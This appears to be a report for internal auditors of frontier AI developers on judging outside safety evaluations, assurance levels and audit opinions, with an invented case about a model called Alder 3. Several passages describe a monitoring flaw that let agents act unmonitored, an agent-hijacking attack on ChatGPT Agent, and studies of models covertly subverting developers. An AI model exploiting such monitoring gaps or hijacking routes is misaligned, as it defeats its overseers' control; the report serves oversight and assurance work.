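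Directors therefore cannot learn from the public report whether their own company did better or worse than the other three. The private report is much better evidence on that question. The internal auditor should obtain it, along with the company's answers to METR's questions and the list of requested redactions. The auditor should also check those answers against internal records, because METR could not verify everything the companies told it.

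METR's freedom to publish has varied widely between engagements. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a third arrangement, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August.

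| METR's work in 2026 | The company's control over what METR published |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Each company could withhold its own non-public information, but could not block the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |
| OpenAI's monitoring system | OpenAI could redact the public summary, and METR could not disclose the redactions |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |

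The statement "METR reviewed this independently" in a board paper could refer to any of these arrangements, so the auditor has to read the contract for that engagement.

In the summer pilot, the two researchers could see OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and kept their devices on the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report and told the researchers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An internal auditor could do so by having a specialist try to exploit each vulnerability in the full report again.

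### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give "employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. thezvi quotes the terms at length.

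| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations | Six weeks | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
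| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Not given | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of monitoring, and Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027.

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do after the summer pilot.

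The rule is stricter for information from OpenAI staff, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

Critics object mainly to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property.

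OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. CNA reports that AI companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. This concern is reasonable, but it is a better reason to restrict copying and devices than to let management choose whom an assessor may interview.

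thezvi welcomes all four assessments but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. He also points out that none of them addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. On an assurance map, this would leave a gap beside the safety framework, and an internal audit function is well placed to fill it. Unlike Apollo, internal auditors could also talk in confidence to an employee who is not on the approved list.

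### The dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers before it announced the agreements. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he saw external auditors negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week. He says he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate, given Altman's public commitment.

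thezvi writes that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, and does not take a position on whether this was justified. All three have since criticised the November terms. Korbak called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back.

The public accounts do not show whether the dismissals were a fair response to a breach of confidentiality. An internal auditor could find out which written rule the researchers allegedly broke, whether anyone had authorised the sharing, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches elsewhere. The auditor would also need to know whether any of the three had already objected to the limits on evaluators, and who decided to dismiss them.

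Even a justified dismissal could make other employees afraid to speak to assessors, which would weaken every conclusion based on interviews. The auditor can ask the assessors whether staff became less forthcoming afterwards. Giving employees written guidance on what they may share would also help.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic has promised its evaluator broader access than OpenAI's November agreements give, but it chose a firm with which it already does business. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. They can also verify that Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments, the subject that OpenAI's four agreements leave out. Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's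 specialist AI business, will lead the work.

Anthropic and Accenture had already formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on the model (Anthropic, 2025). A damaging safety finding could therefore hurt Accenture's consulting business. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation addressed this potential conflict of interest.

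On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they said developers should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it in a way that depends on its findings. Accenture appears not to meet the second condition, because a partnership that trains 30,000 people looks like significant business.

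Anthropic argues that the work is too urgent to wait for a better funding system. It will pay Accenture directly for now, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic also argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help Accenture evaluate models, and says that Anthropic remains responsible for safety. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive and that Anthropic planned to name more evaluators.

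One of these evaluators may be METR, which would use its own funding. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that some staff on one project had close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them and gets some free computing power.

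An auditor cannot simply rank one kind of tie above the other. For Accenture, the auditor could ask how much revenue the firm earns from selling Claude and whether anyone responsible for those sales can influence the evaluators' pay or staffing. For METR, the auditor would find it more useful to know who worked on the assessment and whether anyone with a close relationship graded the results. Having a second evaluator repeat a few of the most important judgements would help in both cases.

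### What government testing adds

Government testers do not depend on developers for income, and they can draw on national security specialists. They can also give rival companies' models the same test, as AISI does with its simulated networks. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work. Both test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, so they still need the company's cooperation.

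OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, in July 2025, government specialists at CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The vulnerabilities at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections, but CAISI then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

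A company that tested each vulnerability on its own might have dismissed both. CAISI's result also gives an auditor stronger evidence about whether a product's safeguards work than a capability score would, because CAISI attacked the released product. But the result covers one product in mid-2025, and the account of it comes from OpenAI.

In 2026 the US government began to formalise its pre-release testing of AI models. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework within 60 days, under which developers would submit eligible models up to 30 days before public release. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration planned to share the details only with companies that might take part. Outsiders therefore cannot see how capable a model must be to qualify for review. Chris McGuire of the Council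 on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

The order also states that the framework creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, so a board paper should not describe a model as "cleared by the government" just because a company submitted it and heard no objection. The government does have other powers, which it used in June to impose export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen security.

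A full evaluation under the AEF-1 standard takes 20 business days, or four weeks, so the 30-day maximum is only just enough. A company that submits a model ten days before release gives the government about a third of that time. The review is also tied to public release, so it may come after months of internal use. An internal auditor at a participating company should get the framework's text, the date of submission and any written feedback. If some of this is classified, the audit team will need someone with the right clearance or will have to tell the board what it could not examine.

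### Four levels of assurance

These engagements differ so much that a board learns very little from hearing one called an "independent evaluation". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an outside audit supports.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, and some internal information about it | Abilities that take skill to bring out, or a gap between documents and practice |
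| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Sample logs, safety cases, decision records, and interviews across several departments | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

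At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, for instance by rerunning a sample of the company's tests. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to deal with deliberate deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

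The paper's many authors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, who therefore helped define levels that would be used to judge their own organisations. They have not rated any of the engagements described here.

METR's Frontier Risk Report fits AAL-1 best, because METR spent about a month on the assessment and depended heavily on what the companies told it. The assessment covered more than AAL-1 requires, since it looked at how each company used and monitored AI as well as at the models. A METR researcher also spent weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors, which was closer to AAL-2 but covered only one control at one company. Rating the whole report AAL-2 could lead directors to believe wrongly that METR had verified the companies' answers.

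Apollo's work at OpenAI could reach AAL-2 for the four claims it covers. It will last four months, and Apollo will see training data, checkpoints, monitoring systems and records of interventions in training. But AAL-2 also calls for interviews across several departments, which OpenAI's selection of staff could prevent, and a review of how the company makes decisions, which appears to be outside Apollo's scope. The rating is provisional until Apollo reports what access it received, and it would not cover OpenAI's evidence on biological or cyber risk.

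SecureBio's four days with Astra fall short of even the few weeks typical of AAL-1.

Brundage and colleagues do not think internal audit can replace outside audits, because a company's own auditors are not independent enough to provide credible assurance by themselves. But internal auditors can make an outside evaluation more reliable by checking statements that the evaluator had to accept unverified. For example, if a company tells an evaluator that it has no more capable model in use, the internal auditor can compare that statement with the training logs and access records. Brundage and colleagues also think an evaluator should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, and an internal auditor can find out what the reason was.

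## Writing the audit opinion

An audit produces a list of findings, for example that a committee approved a release too early or that a team ran too few trials. Gomez and colleagues illustrate a format for each finding, with a risk rating, the impact, a recommendation, management's response and the person responsible for the fix. This format helps managers fix problems one at a time. Directors also need an opinion, the auditor's overall conclusion on whether the company's claim holds.

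To form an opinion from the list of findings, the auditor asks which part of the claim each finding affects, whether it shows that part to be wrong or only leaves it unsupported, and whether it could change the board's decision. Small findings that don't matter individually may matter together.

### Process, measurement and risk

A director who asks whether it was safe to release a model may get an answer to a narrower question. The auditor should make clear which of these an opinion covers:

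| Opinion | Question | What the auditor compares | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Did the company follow its safety framework? | Decisions and records with the framework's text | Whether the records show what people did |
| Measurement | Were the tests good enough to support the conclusion? | Tests and results with the evaluation plan and good practice | Whether someone else could get more out of the model |
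| Risk | Is the danger low? | The company's estimate with an agreed limit | Attackers, defenders and events that nobody has measured |

Auditors can be most confident about process because it concerns a limited number of past events. If a framework prescribes nine steps before a release, the auditor can check all nine, and a colleague who repeats the work should reach the same answer. Auditors can be less confident about measurement. They can be nearly certain that a team calculated a score correctly, but nobody has a complete list of the prompts, tools and training methods that might have raised it.

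An opinion on risk needs sound process, sound measurement, and assumptions about who might attack and what would stop them. For illustration, suppose an auditor is 95% confident that the team ran the tests as described, 80% confident that the tests would have detected the ability, and 70% confident that the threat model includes every important route to harm. If these judgements are independent, the auditor's confidence in the whole argument is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 53%. If the argument fails, the danger could still be low, but the auditor would have little basis for telling the board so.

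There may also be no suitable criteria for judging the risk. Professional accountants follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), when they give assurance on anything other than past financial information. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* requires criteria that different practitioners could apply with reasonably consistent results, and it rules out vague descriptions of expectations. A company that calls a risk "very low" without defining the term has not supplied such a criterion. The auditor needs suitable criteria even to give limited assurance.

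Accountants have partly solved the problem of giving an opinion on statements about the future. In the IAASB's sample wording for a financial forecast, the accountant concludes that the company prepared the forecast properly, not that it will earn the forecast profits. An internal auditor could likewise conclude that the company followed a stated method in preparing its risk estimate, without vouching for the estimate.

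Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for each of their four assurance levels. At the second level, the auditor reproduces the company's capability tests and confirms that it followed its release procedure. Even at the fourth, the auditor confirms only that the company complied with agreed restrictions on training. None of the four samples includes a finding that the risk is low, although Brundage and colleagues elsewhere give agreement that the current risk is low as an example of an overall conclusion.

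A process opinion is the easiest to give but the least informative about danger, because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. The auditor should therefore report on both process and measurement. The IAASB allows separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, each with its own level of assurance.

### The forms an opinion can take

The level of assurance determines how the auditor words a favourable conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor uses a positive form, such as "In our opinion, the company followed its framework in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor uses a negative form, reporting that they noticed nothing to suggest the company did not follow it. This can sound more reassuring than it is, since an auditor who examined very little would also have noticed very little. The IAASB therefore requires a limited-assurance report to summarise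 the work done and explain that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

For limited assurance on a release process, an auditor might mainly interview managers and look for inconsistencies in the file. To reach reasonable assurance, the auditor would also trace individual decisions to their records, test whether controls worked and seek evidence from outside the team.

At either level, the findings may force the auditor to modify the conclusion. The right form depends on what went wrong and how much of the claim it affects:

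| | The problem affects a limited part of the claim | The problem undermines the claim as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the claim "except for" a stated problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects the claim, and in a disclaimer, the auditor refuses to give an opinion. Auditors of financial statements use the same three forms under *ISA 705 (Revised)*.

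A missing record does not require a modified opinion if the auditor can get the same evidence in another way. If a company has lost the log of a model's hashes, for example, the auditor may be able to recompute them from saved checkpoints.

Guidance differs on what to do when a company withholds evidence. Gomez and colleagues say the auditor should give only limited assurance, and they read the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards as allowing this. The IAASB does not accept missing evidence as a reason to switch from reasonable to limited assurance during an engagement, so the auditor has to qualify the opinion or disclaim one. The IAASB's rule is safer for frontier AI because, without it, a company could withhold its most awkward records and still get a favourable opinion at a lower level of assurance. An auditor can respect both positions by setting the level of assurance during planning,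 based on the access promised, and treating any later shortfall in access as grounds for a modified opinion.

Internal auditors can borrow these forms without being bound by the accountants' standard. They should not claim to have followed it unless they meet all its requirements, including those on quality control. The IAASB warns that a phrase such as "performed by reference to ISAE 3000" may mislead readers.

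### An invented case

The company, model and figures in this case are invented. A developer, Alder, wants to release its model Alder 3 and claims that the model falls below the biological threshold in Alder's safety framework. A model crosses the threshold if it at least doubles the share of novices who complete a fixed set of harmless laboratory tasks. Alder's evaluation plan also requires that the model, working alone as an agent, succeed in fewer than 5% of attempts at related tasks on a computer. Alder's internal auditors have planned their work to provide reasonable assurance.

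The records of the decision are mostly in order. The framework lists nine steps, and Alder completed eight of them correctly. For the ninth, the release committee should have read an outside review before deciding, but it decided two days before the review arrived.

The file contains four pieces of evidence about the model's ability:

| Evidence | What the auditor can conclude | Support for the claim |
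|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test, score of 96% | The test is saturated, so it cannot show that the model lacks the ability | None |
| Agent runs, 0 successes in 20 | The true success rate could still be as high as 14% | Weak |
| Uplift trial on the previous model, Alder 2 | The trial did not test Alder 3, and its result is imprecise | Weak |
| Outside review, five days of access | The reviewers found no dangerous ability but had no time to retrain the model | Weak |

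The uplift trial is the only item that measures what the threshold describes. Six of 60 novices succeeded with Alder 2 and five of 60 without it, so the ratio of the success rates is 1.2. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√(1/6 − 1/60 + 1/5 − 1/60) = 0.577

The 95% interval is therefore 1.2 × e^(±1.96 × 0.577), or 0.39 to 3.7. It includes the threshold of 2, so the trial could not establish that even Alder 2 was below it.

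The agent runs are less relevant because a model that cannot finish a task alone may still help a person finish it. Several weak items of evidence can add up to a strong case if each rules out a different way for the claim to be wrong, but none of the four here rules out the possibility that Alder 3 doubles a novice's chance of success.

The auditor might write:

> *To the board of directors, 12 May.* We examined the claim that Alder 3 falls below the biological threshold in the safety framework. We did not examine other dangers, or other models that the company uses internally. We give a *qualified opinion* on process, with reasonable assurance. In our opinion, the company followed its framework in all material respects, except that the release committee decided before it received the outside review. We give an *adverse opinion* on measurement, with reasonable assurance. In our opinion,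 the company's tests do not establish that Alder 3 falls below the threshold. The knowledge test is saturated. Twenty failed agent runs are consistent with a success rate of 14%, and the evaluation plan requires a rate below 5%. The uplift trial tested an earlier model and could not rule out a doubling. The outside reviewers had five days. We *disclaim an opinion* on capability and risk because we could not obtain enough evidence to conclude whether Alder 3 falls below the threshold or whether the risk of releasing it is low. This is not a finding that the model is dangerous.

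The measurement opinion is adverse because the auditor has enough evidence to say that the tests fall short. Nobody knows whether the model is below the threshold, so the auditor disclaims an opinion on that. The process opinion is qualified rather than adverse because the late review contained nothing that would have changed the decision. If it had contained a serious warning, the auditor would have to consider whether the delay undermined the whole decision.

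The auditor should also tell the board what would improve the opinion:

- *A new uplift trial on Alder 3.* Suppose 8.3% of novices succeed without the model and it gives them no help. Alder would then need about 360 people per group for an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes a doubling.
- *More agent runs.* Another 39 failures on new, independent tasks would bring the total to 59, the smallest number that rules out a success rate of 5%. A plan that allows for one success would need 93 runs.
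- *A longer outside review.* The reviewers would need at least 20 business days, a version without refusals, the full transcripts and permission to retrain the model.
- *A harder knowledge test.* This would help only if Alder 3 lacked knowledge that novices need and could not get elsewhere.

A reassuring result from the new trial would help most. Together with a longer review, it could support at least limited assurance that Alder 3 falls below the threshold. Comparing the advice of the two models would be cheaper but would not be enough, because Alder never showed that Alder 2 was below the threshold. Before the auditors could give an opinion on overall risk, the company would have to set a limit and describe how it estimates the risk.

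### The same model with a safeguards claim

After reading this opinion, Alder could withdraw its claim, assume that Alder 3 crosses the threshold and rely on safeguards instead. The knowledge test, the agent runs and the old trial would then hardly matter, and the outside review would count only if the reviewers had attacked the finished product.

Suppose Alder promises in its framework that a skilled attacker will not get a complete set of dangerous instructions within 40 hours. Alder hires 12 specialists to try, and all of them fail, over a total of 6,000 attempts. Management therefore reports an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate per attempt. But the promise is about attackers, and one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. With 12 independent attackers, the upper bound on the share who could succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%, at 95% confidence.

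Internal audit planned this second engagement for limited assurance. It checks two months of logs and finds that the classifiers screened all the traffic on Alder's own servers. Two partner companies run the model on their servers, however, and Alder could not provide their logs. The auditor might write:

> We give a qualified opinion, with limited assurance, on the safeguards on Alder 3. Based on the work summarised in this report, and except for traffic at two partner companies, whose logs we could not obtain, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the safeguards failed to meet the framework's requirements between 1 March and 30 April. We express no opinion on whether the risk of misuse is low.

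The opinion gives dates because, under the IAASB's rules, a conclusion about a process normally covers only the period examined. With the partners' logs, the auditor could remove the qualification. The auditor could also get reasonable assurance that the classifiers screened the traffic, because this can be checked directly. Reasonable assurance that skilled attackers will fail would be much harder to get, since even bringing the upper bound on their success rate below 5% would require testing 59 specialists and having all of them fail.

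The auditor would also need evidence about the security of the weights. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can protect its public product well while leaving its training systems or stored weights exposed. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

### Objections to relying on internal audit

Management could press the auditor to soften an opinion like the one on Alder 3, for instance by moving the measurement finding to an appendix. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence a formally independent audit team. In response, he proposes direct reporting to the board and outside checks, including external auditors and independent red teams. He does not think it is enough for developers to adopt internal audit voluntarily, and expects that regulation may eventually require it, as it does in some other industries.

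Outside checks are less useful against this kind of pressure if management also chooses who performs them. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They discuss a body for AI similar to the board that the United States set up to oversee listed companies' auditors after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. A developer's directors can already ask for the first draft of each opinion and management's comments on it, which would show them what changed.

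A favourable opinion may also give false comfort. Schuett notes a concern that a company may gain more legitimacy from being seen to have an external audit than from anything the auditors find, and he thinks the same could apply to internal audit. He also expects the first frontier developer with an internal audit function to get most of the good publicity, which gives companies a reason to set one up even if it changes nothing.

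Before the Equifax breach, an auditor who checked only whether the company had risk registers and incident policies would have given an accurate and favourable report, despite the unpatched vulnerabilities. In the Boeing 737 MAX case, audits of day-to-day operations exposed a gap between written procedures and practice, and Gomez and colleagues link that gap to fatal incidents. Both cases support testing controls in practice, but neither shows how often internal audit prevents a disaster.

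Even an accurate opinion can mislead if readers apply it too widely. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an audit that finds a company's main product well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere. They recommend that audit reports state what the auditors excluded and why, and that outsiders receive a redacted version or a summary. They also want assurance to lapse or drop to a lower level when the system changes materially. Boards should also be wary of green lights on a dashboard. The IAASB lets practitioners report with a symbol only if a written report is readily available alongside it.

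The third objection is that auditors may lack the skill to recognise a weak test. Schuett accepts that the value of internal audit depends mainly on the people who do it, and that few candidates know both auditing and AI. When he wrote, there were no established methods for auditing frontier AI internally. He suggests training some experienced auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing, and giving both groups AI tools. Research he cites identifies auditors' technical competence as one factor in the quality of IT audits. This supports his remedy, but it also means a team without that competence is likely to do poor work.

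In the Alder case, anyone who knows the formula can see that 20 runs are too few, but only a specialist can judge whether the agent had the right tools. An outside expert can make that judgement, but the audit team still needs to know enough to question the expert's work. A board can test its auditors by having someone plant ten realistic faults in an old evaluation file. If the auditors find only six, directors have reason to doubt a favourable measurement opinion from the same team.

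Audits also cause delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit could plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months. He argues that delay can be in a developer's own interest, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But that loss followed an embarrassing product error, so it is weak evidence that investors would reward caution about catastrophic risk. Alder's directors could avoid much of the delay by assuming that the model has crossed the threshold. Internal audit could then examine the safeguards without waiting for a trial with about 720 participants.
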